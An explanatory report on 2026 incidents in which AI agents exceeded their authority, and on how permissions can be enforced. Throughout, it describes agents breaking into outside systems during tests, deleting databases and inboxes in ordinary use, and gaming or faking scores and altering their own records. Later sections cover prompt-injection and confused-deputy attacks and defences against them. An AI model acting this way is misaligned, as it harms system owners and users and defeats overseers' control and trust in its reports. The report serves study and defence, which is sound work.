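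In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a data portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, in June. The agent was taking an internal OpenAI evaluation that involved answering questions about Australia. According to Сизов, agents tried four government websites and got into one, where they also wrote files to an internal server. iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files, which seem to have been statistics and not patients' records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage".

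Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, traced more cases from the outside. Agents had been sending requests through urlquery.net, a web security service, and the service's records preserved about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. From these Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, identified attempts to hack three providers of public data:

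- the University of New Mexico, on 25 and 26 May
- Data USA, a free site that charts US government statistics, on 28 May
- the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, on 20 and 21 June

The Australian institute's site is easy to confuse with the Medicare portal, and Deutscher (2026), in *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm*, appears to treat them as the same site. Deutscher reports that a web security company blocked two of the attempts in the Transluce case, and that the agents then got past the bot filters on a server developers used for testing. Transluce linked the Australian and Data USA attempts to OpenAI's agents. It is unclear who ran the agents in the New Mexico case.

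A week later, Cable and colleagues reported two more crude attempts in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026). One was on a US Department of Education database about civil rights in schools and the other was on Canada's national library and archives. Both failed. Agents had also probed sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states, sometimes breaking the sites' usage rules. The researchers found no case in these records of an agent obtaining information that wasn't already public.

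In September, Fortune (2026) reported that agents had collected access keys that people had left exposed on the web and used them to pull data from an FBI crime statistics site. Using someone else's exposed key is unauthorised access, even if the data is not sensitive.

Agents also used other people's websites to communicate with each other. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year. The Express Tribune (2026), carrying a Reuters investigation, reports that agents used more than 10 other sites and describes the activity as closer to spam than to hacking. For the owner of a small website, the harm is mostly clutter and the work of removing it.

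Most of the recorded incidents involve models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but some involve other developers' models. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes a volunteer's report that models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families tried to get past registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency during benchmark runs. The volunteer could not establish that any succeeded.

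### Deletions in ordinary use

Agents have also caused damage while doing everyday work for the people who chose to use them.

In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, wrote on X that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had been working in a test environment. When it ran into a problem with a credential, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used the token to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The rental firms were missing recent bookings until Railway recovered the data.

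In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had interrupted an Amazon cloud service for 13 hours in December 2025 by deciding to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon disputed that AI was to blame. It said that an employee had broader permissions than intended, that the same thing could have happened with any tool, and that the interruption affected only a cost-tracking service in one region of China. Both accounts could be true, since the agent chose to delete the environment and the permissions allowed it to.

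Also in February, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described losing control of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent connected to her email. She had told it to check with her before acting, but it began deleting messages in bulk. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but that had no effect, so she ran to the computer it was on and shut it down.

These accounts have less evidence behind them than the laboratories' reports. Crane and Yue published their own versions, the Financial Times relied on people inside Amazon, and no independent party has examined full transcripts the way METR did for Hugging Face. The basic events are not in serious doubt, though, and all three happened to people who work with software for a living.

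### How tests differ from deployment

The safeguards are the most obvious difference. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that its released models come with classifiers, programs that check what goes into and out of a model in real time and block prohibited cyber activity. Organisations that test a model's hacking ability get versions with reduced safeguards. Anthropic checked its safeguards against the three break-ins it had studied in depth and found that the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. It also found that a separate check on autonomous actions, which is part of products such as Claude Code, would have blocked two. OpenAI also says the guardrails on its products would have recognised the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Each company was assessing its own product after the event, when it knew what to look for.

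The task matters as well. A capture-the-flag exercise instructs the model to break into something, and Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks for an attack. Some of OpenAI's agents were also allowed far more computation than customers can buy, so they could keep trying for longer after the legitimate routes had failed.

This explains the cybersecurity incidents better than the others. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was supposed to be answering questions, and Haiku 4.5 was making up harmless tasks for web pages. A classifier that looks for hacking would be unlikely to stop a false tip, which is a few polite sentences in a form.

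Deployment is more dangerous than testing in one respect. Agents in tests usually start with no access to anything valuable and have to find a way in, while a company's own agent starts with working credentials for its email, databases or payment service. The agent at PocketOS didn't have to hack anything, because the token it found was valid and the hosting service carried out what the token allowed.

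### The cases side by side, and what they cannot show

| Case | Task | Conditions | What the agent did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Security test | Safeguards reduced; agents broke out of isolation | Ran code on 41 servers; took private code and data | Compromised systems and credentials; private data copied |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Security test | Safeguards off; internet on by mistake | Broke into outside systems | Few details public |
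| Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 | Security test | Same | Entered a real company's database | User data taken, records deleted |
| Claude Mythos 5 and PyPI, 2026 | Security test | Same | Published a malicious package | 15 systems ran it; one security company breached |
| Anthropic research model, 2026 | Security test | Same | Scanned 9,000 targets and entered one | One company's application compromised |
| Claude Mythos 5 at the UK institute, July 2026 | Institute's test | Safeguards off; internet on by design | Took unauthorised actions on the live internet | None found |
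| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Philadelphia police, July 2026 | Example tasks on web pages | Live websites; instructions left a gap | Sent a false homicide tip | Tip marked as spam |
| OpenAI agent and Medicare portal, June 2026 | Questions about Australia | Internal evaluation | Opened non-public files | No personal data believed accessed |
| Other sites traced by Transluce, 2026 | Mostly finding data | Operator not always known | Probed sites and attempted hacks | No non-public data found taken from the US and Canadian sites |
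| PocketOS, April 2026 | Coding | Ordinary use; token too powerful | Deleted a database and its backups | Bookings unavailable until recovery |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Changes to a cloud service | Ordinary use; permissions too broad | Deleted an environment | 13-hour interruption |
| Summer Yue's inbox, February 2026 | Sorting email | Ordinary use | Deleted messages in bulk | Lost email |

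None of this shows how likely a given agent is to exceed its authority, because nobody has counted how many agents are running or how many tasks they complete. The closest thing to a rate comes from Anthropic's first search, which found six offending runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But that search missed the January case, and the total includes every run in which Claude might have had internet access. If only a few of those runs were online, the rate among them was much higher. The figure also doesn't cover work such as refunds or email. For its study of autonomy, Anthropic classified a sample of nearly a million customer tool calls, which is closer to ordinary work, but it sorted the actions by whether they could be undone, not by whether anyone had permitted them.

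Disclosure is selective too. OpenAI confirmed the takeover of the German wiki only after Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan. Anthropic found its cases because it searched for them, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach in July hadn't noticed anything. A developer that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes the results will look worse than one that never searches, so the number of incidents per company is a poor measure of how well its models behave. Transluce can find only those agents that left traces in public records. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who identified 18 of the additional websites that OpenAI's agents used, told Reuters it was "almost certain" that there was more to find.

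Ordinary companies have even less reason to publish. The deployment cases became public because a founder was angry, a researcher was willing to be embarrassed and some Amazon employees talked to a newspaper. All three incidents were also easy to spot, since people quickly notice when a database or an inbox disappears. If the shop's agent refunded a whole tea set when the customer was owed for one cup, the shop might never find out, and the mistake would not appear in any of these sources.

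## Why do agents go beyond what they were allowed to do?

Most of the agents that overreached in 2026 were trying to finish their assigned task. In the four break-ins during its own tests, Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned exercise. Investigators have suggested several possible reasons why the agents carried on once the exercise took them beyond what they were allowed to do: their authority was unclear, some tasks were impossible, training had rewarded results regardless of how the model got them, the agents were too persistent, and their reasoning was biased towards continuing. Several of these can be true of the same incident, so it takes experiments to tell how much each one matters.

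### Why Anthropic revised its first account

In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures, because the internet connection was open by mistake and Claude appeared to mistake real systems for part of the exercise. The evidence for the second point was that Claude regularly called the internet a simulation in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

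Researchers can test what leads an agent to go beyond what it was allowed to do by editing the written record of the task that its model works from. They cut the record off at any point, change a line and let the model continue. Another model makes up the tool results from then on, so the experiment doesn't touch real systems. If the model behaves differently over many reruns with the changed line, that line affects its behavior. Anthropic calls this method resampling.

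The most worrying results concern Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious package on the software site PyPI. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model single tool results from that run, without the rest of the record, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of them real. In the original run, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as real in 1% of its actions, described it as part of the simulation in 72%, and didn't address the question in the rest. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the copies had to answer a question that the original could ignore. But when the original took a position, it nearly always chose simulation. The model could recognise the evidence as real when shown it in isolation, but mostly read it as simulated during the task.

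Anthropic then altered the evidence at the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. It still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns, roughly the same as without the signs. If the model had attacked because it mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, the added signs should have made attacks rarer. Only an outright statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to publish in 22% of reruns.

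Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the translation contained a signal that the environment was real. The translations can contain fabricated content, so Anthropic treats this only as a weak hint that the model's statements did not match its internal state.

### Unclear authority

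Claude Opus 4.7 is the best example of an agent going too far because its authority was unclear. It attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's. When Anthropic inserted questions into the record, the model said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it was authorised to access the system. Further proof that the company was real therefore made almost no difference. The model took some action against the company's site in 67% of reruns with the proof and 69% without it. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero.

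The model could have worked out the limit of its authorisation for itself. Whenever the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged that the system was not covered. But it raised the question unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns.

The statement in Anthropic's exercises that Claude had no internet access described the environment, so once it turned out to be false, it gave the model no instruction to follow. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" and to state which targets and actions the exercise permits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) left a similar gap in its July test by not instructing the models to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

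Clearer instructions probably help a lot. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise outside systems during the ExploitGym security test could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and harness of its commercial products. The experiments changed the instructions and the harness together, so the effect of the instructions alone is unclear.

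Still, unclear authority cannot explain cases where agents knew they were going beyond what they were allowed to do. The METR and Redwood Research assessment, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes agents that recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their tasks and joined it anyway.

### Tasks that cannot be completed

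An agent that cannot finish its task properly has to stop, ask for help or find another way. ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their improvised message board. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task.

Anthropic's cases follow the same pattern. Its unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target and tried to abort, but the abort command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

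Letting an agent quit an impossible task makes a large difference. Anthropic reran the research model with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible and it gave a valid reason. When the reruns started at the point where the model discovered that its target was down, it quit within four turns every time. When they started later, with the model already deliberating about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of them. The option to quit seems to work best before the agent has started on an alternative.

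Impossible tasks are common outside security tests too. The shop's agent faces one whenever a refund exceeds the manager's limit or an order has no payment reference. Models respond to such tasks very differently. Anthropic gave eight models programming and data tasks that they could not complete without probing or crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

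### Training that rewards results however obtained

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. If the score reflects only the result, training also strengthens shortcuts. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the score without doing the task as intended.

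OpenAI found examples of cheating in the training of the models that attacked Hugging Face. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, copied the original and got a positive score. Another had to set the time on a post, but its interface didn't allow this, so it gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. OpenAI reports that cheating increased over the training runs behind the incident. Probing of systems outside the task also increased in the one run for which OpenAI gives the trend.

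The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have pursued a passing score more than a solution. Wijk and colleagues report that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents could produce the right answer to any task. They held these answers back because they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not built in such a check, so the answers would have passed. The agents spent days trying to make a false success look legitimate, and apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also researched ways to alter their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small alterations. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

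Anthropic came closest to a controlled test of reward hacking as a cause. It deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 environments in which models could cheat. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this version attacked in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. So rewarded cheating can produce this kind of behaviour. But one of those eight models, Mythos 5, had broken into a real company's database. Either the simulation lacked something that mattered in the real case, or reward hacking is only part of the explanation for Mythos 5.

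Anthropic did not find a single root cause for that model's behaviour. Mild forms of biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of attempts early in training to 2.0% late in training, which suggests that training did not directly reward them. A more likely contributor is that Anthropic left out some training tasks that were impossible to complete and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the version without them because staff found it much more usable. That version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more training of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

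Outsiders can't check these explanations without access to the training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. METR also recommends experiments that remove parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

### Persistence and biased reasoning

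Customers want agents that keep working through difficulties, and OpenAI's models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. The more computation the models could use, the more likely they were to join the message board. OpenAI blames the incident on a combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents. Those messages did not persuade every agent; one quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

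Agents can also become less likely to follow an instruction as they persist with a task. Anthropic inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 record that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model received before its next action, the model stopped in 90% of reruns. With one turn of its own work in between, it stopped in 55%, and with three turns, in 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely. If this holds in ordinary work, an agent told "no refunds over $100" at the start of a long task may not follow that limit several hours later.

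The same momentum may have affected how Mythos 5 read the evidence. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 of nearly 1,900 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package. The model acknowledged possible harm more often when researchers promised that the operators would not read its reply (27% of answers, compared with 13% normally). When researchers asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

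The research model was only slightly more responsive to evidence. When Anthropic reran it from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of reruns. It always stopped when the researchers began its chain of thought with a statement that the target was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated.

### The UK institute's replay

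The institute investigated the same questions in an incident of its own. In the most serious run of its July test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs.

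When the record of a long task becomes too long for the model, the harness replaces it with a summary. For the replay in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification.

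Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. With only about four, it usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition therefore worked far better than facts about who would get hurt. The attack counts include runs in which the model only prepared for an attack.

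Five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked when they had stated that attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between statements and actions depends on the question the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight or absent for the others.

The replay also gives the best evidence of bias rather than ordinary error. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In the most common one, Mythos 5 took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a persona planted for the exercise, though many human programmers have such a file. In some answers, the model treated a date in 2026 as proof of a simulation. Every invalid argument favoured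 the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary mistakes should sometimes point the other way. Mythos 5 also gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation.

### Newer models and the problem of test awareness

To compare models, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. An action counted as severe if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 took at least one severe action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 other simulated scenarios and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The table shows the four models tested in both comparisons and in Anthropic's sandbox tasks.

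| Model | Severe action in Anthropic's exercise | Attempted sandbox escape | Attempted delivery of malicious code in the UK scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did worst in all three columns. The ranking is more reliable than the absolute figures, because in Anthropic's exercise the model running the simulation tried to bring out bad behaviour. A model can also score low for reasons other than concern about harm or scope. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery in the UK scenarios, but when it held back, the main reason in its chain of thought was practical obstacles.

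The newer Claude Opus 5.5 never attempted delivery in the UK scenarios and never continued the attack in the replay of the July incident.

A model can recognise a test, which can distort the results in either direction, so Anthropic may not have fixed most of the problem. A model that concludes that nothing around it is real may do things it wouldn't do to real people, which makes the measured rate too high. In Anthropic's exercise, the model treated the environment, or the people in it, as fake in every run with a severe action. GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of the UK runs, but it also stated in 89% of them that its tool results were fabricated.

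A model that concludes that it is being tested may behave better than usual, which makes the measured rate too low. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of the UK runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. They think recognising the test may also partly explain why Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replay.

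Reruns of the real incidents avoid part of this difficulty because their records contain evidence from real systems. Starting just before the harmful steps in three incidents, Mythos 5.1 declined to proceed in roughly 75% to 85% of reruns. Mythos 5 declined in about 23% of reruns of its own incident. Opus 5 was less consistent, always declining in the Mythos 5 incident but almost never in the research model's. These results suggest some real improvement, although the reruns covered only the model's next turn and started from another model's work.

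Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. One reason is that models also mistake real work for a simulation. They cite an OpenAI figure that a model did this in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic.

### An engineering failure or a failure of the model?

Nearly all the laboratory incidents needed a fault in the set-up, which supports the view that they were mainly engineering failures. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Most of the triggers were also ordinary faults, such as a machine on a timer, a broken abort command or a scope that nobody had written down. Engineers can fix all of these without understanding why the model behaves as it does.

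The opposing view is that a well-behaved model would have stopped anyway. The strongest evidence for this is that models behave very differently in the same situation. UK AISI ran its July exercise 122 times with several models, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Containment can also fail through unknown flaws, as it did at OpenAI. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

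The experiments support both views. Changing the instructions changed what a model did, and models given the same instructions behaved differently from one another. A company that uses connected agents has different options from a laboratory, though. A laboratory can usually cut a hacking test off from the internet and still get its results, but the shop can't cut its support agent off from the payment service, because the agent is there to issue refunds. The shop also can't retrain the model. It can choose one with a better record, give it a way to stop and ask, and make sure that the payment service refuses a $900 refund whatever the agent concludes about its authority.

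## How are an agent's permissions set and enforced?

A payment service can block a $900 refund requested by an agent only if someone has set the agent's permissions beforehand and software outside the model checks each call against them. The service also needs to distinguish the agent from the manager, which is hard when both use the same login.

### Whose login does the agent use?

The shop's agent sends its apologies through the manager's mail login, so it can do anything in that mailbox that the manager can, such as deleting years of correspondence. The mail service records everything the agent does there as the manager's actions. If a customer's address goes to a stranger, no one can tell from the log whether the manager or the agent sent it.

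An agent with its own identity is easier to control. The shop can let it read the support folder and send replies but not delete anything. Its actions appear in the log under its own name, and the shop can switch it off without locking the manager out.

The US standards agency NIST has proposed a project on identifying agents and controlling their access in a February 2026 draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Access systems would distinguish agents from people and link each agent to the person it acts for, so that logs can show both. The project would build on existing standards, including OAuth for access tokens and SPIFFE, which gives running programs a cryptographic identity. Much of the draft consists of questions to the industry, such as how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action.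 It covers agents inside a company and leaves agents from unknown outside parties, such as those that visit a shop's website, for later.

Existing standards don't fit agents very well. The Frontier Model Forum points out that OAuth and similar standards assume predictable software and a single authenticated party, either a person or a machine. When an agent issues refunds for a manager, both the agent and the manager are parties, and nobody can fully predict what the agent will do.

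### The confused deputy

Giving the agent its own identity can also expose data to users who aren't allowed to see it. Suppose the whole staff uses the support agent, which has its own access to the wage records. A warehouse worker who can't open those records asks the agent to summarise them. The agent has permission to read them, so the file service returns them.

The confused deputy problem occurs when a program is tricked into using its rights for someone who lacks them. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write in the directory that held a company's billing file. A user named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

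*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) applies the term to a model that uses a legitimate capability "for an unintended principal or purpose". Many prompt injections fit this description. For example, a stranger with no right to issue refunds might email the shop instructions that lead its agent, which has that right, to issue one.

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related failure called authority confusion, in which an agent treats something it has read as permission to act. In one of the paper's examples, a document labels an outside web address as an "audit" endpoint. The agent may use that label as information, but the label doesn't authorise it to send company reports there. Under the paper's rule, only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise an action with effects outside the agent.

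The file service would have to check both the agent's identity and whom the agent is working for, and refuse to share the wage records when the warehouse worker is asking. Checking identity alone doesn't solve the problem, because the agent is who it claims to be.

### Scopes, short-lived tokens and least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its current task needs. The shop's payment key breaks this rule because it can refund any order. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) summarises advice from OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks: least privilege, human approval for high-risk actions, keeping outside content separate, and testing with simulated attacks.

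Scopes, the permissions attached to an access token, are the usual way to limit access, but they are too coarse to restrict an agent to what its current task needs. Zhu and Wang point out that scopes cover everything an integration may ever need to do. A company may let an agent read records and export them in bulk because some tasks need exports. When someone then asks for a summary of this month's records, the agent can still export them all. The token that the coding agent found at PocketOS was too broad in the same way.

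Short-lived tokens limit how long an agent can use its access. A token that expires after an hour is useless to an agent that finds it in an old file the next day. Until it expires, the token still grants its full permissions, and an agent can issue many refunds in an hour. Qin and colleagues therefore also let permission expire after a set number of steps or at the end of the task.

Under what the Frontier Model Forum calls adaptive least privilege, a system grants each permission when a task needs it and revokes it straight afterwards. The Forum considers this approach promising but lists it as an open research question. It is awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every morning, because they need the same access each time.

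### Checking each tool call

A more precise approach is to check every tool call before it runs. When the model proposes a call, the harness compares the tool's name, the arguments and the current situation with a fixed policy, and sends the call only if the policy allows it.

For the manager's refund request, the policy could be as short as this:

```
Refuse every call that no rule allows.

Allow issue_refund if:
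  1. the customer is one of the 14 on the manager's list, and
  2. refunds to this customer, including this one,
     total at most $100, and
  3. fewer than 20 refunds have gone out today.
```

Suppose the shop has issued six refunds today and the agent proposes an $18 refund for the customer with the broken cup. The customer is on the list, the total for that customer would be $18, and six is fewer than 20, so the harness sends the call to the payment service and raises the count to seven.

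Next, the agent proposes a $900 refund for another customer on the list. The first and third conditions hold, but the second doesn't, so the payment service never receives the call. The model gets an error message and may try again, perhaps with nine refunds of $100. The first refund would go through and the other eight would fail, because the second condition limits the total refunded to each customer. If it limited only the size of each refund, all nine would go through.

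The policy limits the possible loss from this request to $1,400, but it doesn't ensure that each refund is correct. A $90 refund for a whole tea set meets all three conditions even if the customer broke only one cup. The manager also has to supply the list. If the agent compiles it from the emails and nobody checks it, an outsider can get onto the list by sending an email. The harness has to take the running totals from its own records, not from the model's output.

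In ToolFence, a system by Li and colleagues, the harness reserves one use of a permission before it sends the call. If the connection drops during a refund and nobody knows whether the payment went through, that use stays reserved until someone finds out. This prevents a second refund if the agent tries again.

Some tool calls are safe alone but dangerous after certain other calls. Contacting the internet to check the weather is fine, but it is riskier just after the agent has read the customer file. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses a logic language to write rules for such combinations. The rules gave the right answer in all 20 test scenarios, and did considerably worse without the parts about combinations. A hand-written scoring program and a language model also got all 20 right when given the same facts, so the test gives little evidence about which method is best.

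These controls work only for calls visible to the harness. Qin and colleagues caution that a guard can't enforce anything if the agent's software hides effects inside a tool server or runs generated code outside the guard. If the shop's agent can run code and read the payment key, it can contact the payment service directly and bypass the refund policy.

### Who writes the rules?

The manager could write the refund policy in a few minutes, but nobody will write a policy by hand for every request. Four recent systems therefore draft the rules automatically from the user's request. They differ mainly in how they prevent those rules from permitting too much.

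*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to draft rules about which tools an agent may call and with what arguments, then revise them as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that can settle logical questions exactly, compares each revision with the rules in force. A revision takes effect automatically only if every call it allows was already allowed. Any other revision needs approval.

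In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email, one of which is to post a summary on the messaging service Slack. Posting requires a new permission, which someone has to approve. When the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the system automatically narrows the rule to allow messages only to that user. Another email contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction leads the drafting model to propose a rule for sending mail, the solver flags the rule as an expansion of the agent's permissions.

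*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write Progent's policies by hand, and that malicious tool results may lead its update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver prevents the second problem only if someone reviews each expansion of the agent's permissions. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the solver's guarantee gave no protection, and the steep drop in successful attacks came from initial rules that were already narrow. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

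**AIRGuard** works out what the task authorises and compares it with the target and likely effect of each action. It can allow the action, ask the user, inspect the code, isolate it or block it. In one test case, a script for packaging an add-on also removed safety notes from a file of instructions. Two other defences let the script run because it fitted the task. AIRGuard didn't, because the task didn't authorise running code, but this also meant the agent couldn't do the packaging.

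The same policy stops far fewer attacks when it is only written in the model's instructions than when software enforces it. Qin and colleagues found that with GPT-5.4-mini, instructions alone reduced the attack success rate from 22% to 17%, while the full guard reduced it to 4%. However, the agent completed only 75% of legitimate tasks with the guard, compared with 86% with instructions alone.

Zhu and Wang's **intent-based authorisation** creates a short-lived certificate for each request. The certificate lists the kinds of action, the records and the effects that the request covers, and it can only narrow the permissions the company has already granted. The system hides tools the request doesn't need and turns many risky actions into drafts for a person to review.

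**ToolFence** ties each permission to particular argument values, or to the source those values must come from, such as the bill a user asked the agent to pay. Each permission can be used only a limited number of times and only at a certain stage of the task.

Li and colleagues collected proposed tool calls from banking tasks and added some of their own that broke the rules in known ways. A check on the tool alone let through 89% of the unauthorised calls, while one that also covered sources, stage and number of uses let through 6%. No version refused a legitimate call. The unauthorised calls that still passed the fuller check all came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord.

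| System | Who sets the rules | What it refuses | Effect on attacks | Effect on legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent (Shi and colleagues) | A model drafts them; expansions need approval | Calls whose tool or arguments fit no rule | Success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Completion stayed about the same |
| AIRGuard (Qin and colleagues) | Software derives them from the task and the operator's policy | Actions the task doesn't justify | Success fell from 36.3% to 5.5% | Completion fell from 88% to 84%; on a second test, from 86–94% to 72–78% |
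| Intent certificates (Zhu and Wang) | A model derives them from the request, within the company's limits | Calls outside the certificate | Of 198 trials, none ended in an unsafe action and 40 in an unsafe draft | Of 108 trials, none finished outright and 36 ended in a draft |
| ToolFence (Li and colleagues) | A model drafts them; a second model can fill gaps | Wrong values, sources, stage or number of uses | Success fell from 21.2% to 0% | Completion fell from 66.3% to 64.3% |

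The table can't be used to rank the systems, because the researchers used different models and tests. Progent and ToolFence were both tested on AgentDojo, but its attacks succeeded almost twice as often against the unprotected agent in the Progent study, which used the older GPT-4o. Newer models resist more of these attacks even without added protection. With Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

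ToolFence's perfect score on AgentDojo also doesn't carry over to harder attacks. When the attacker spread instructions over several records that the agent read during a long task, attacks on the same model still succeeded 29.4% of the time, down from 76.3%. Li and colleagues explain that such attacks can make a malicious step look necessary to the task, so the reviewing model may approve it.

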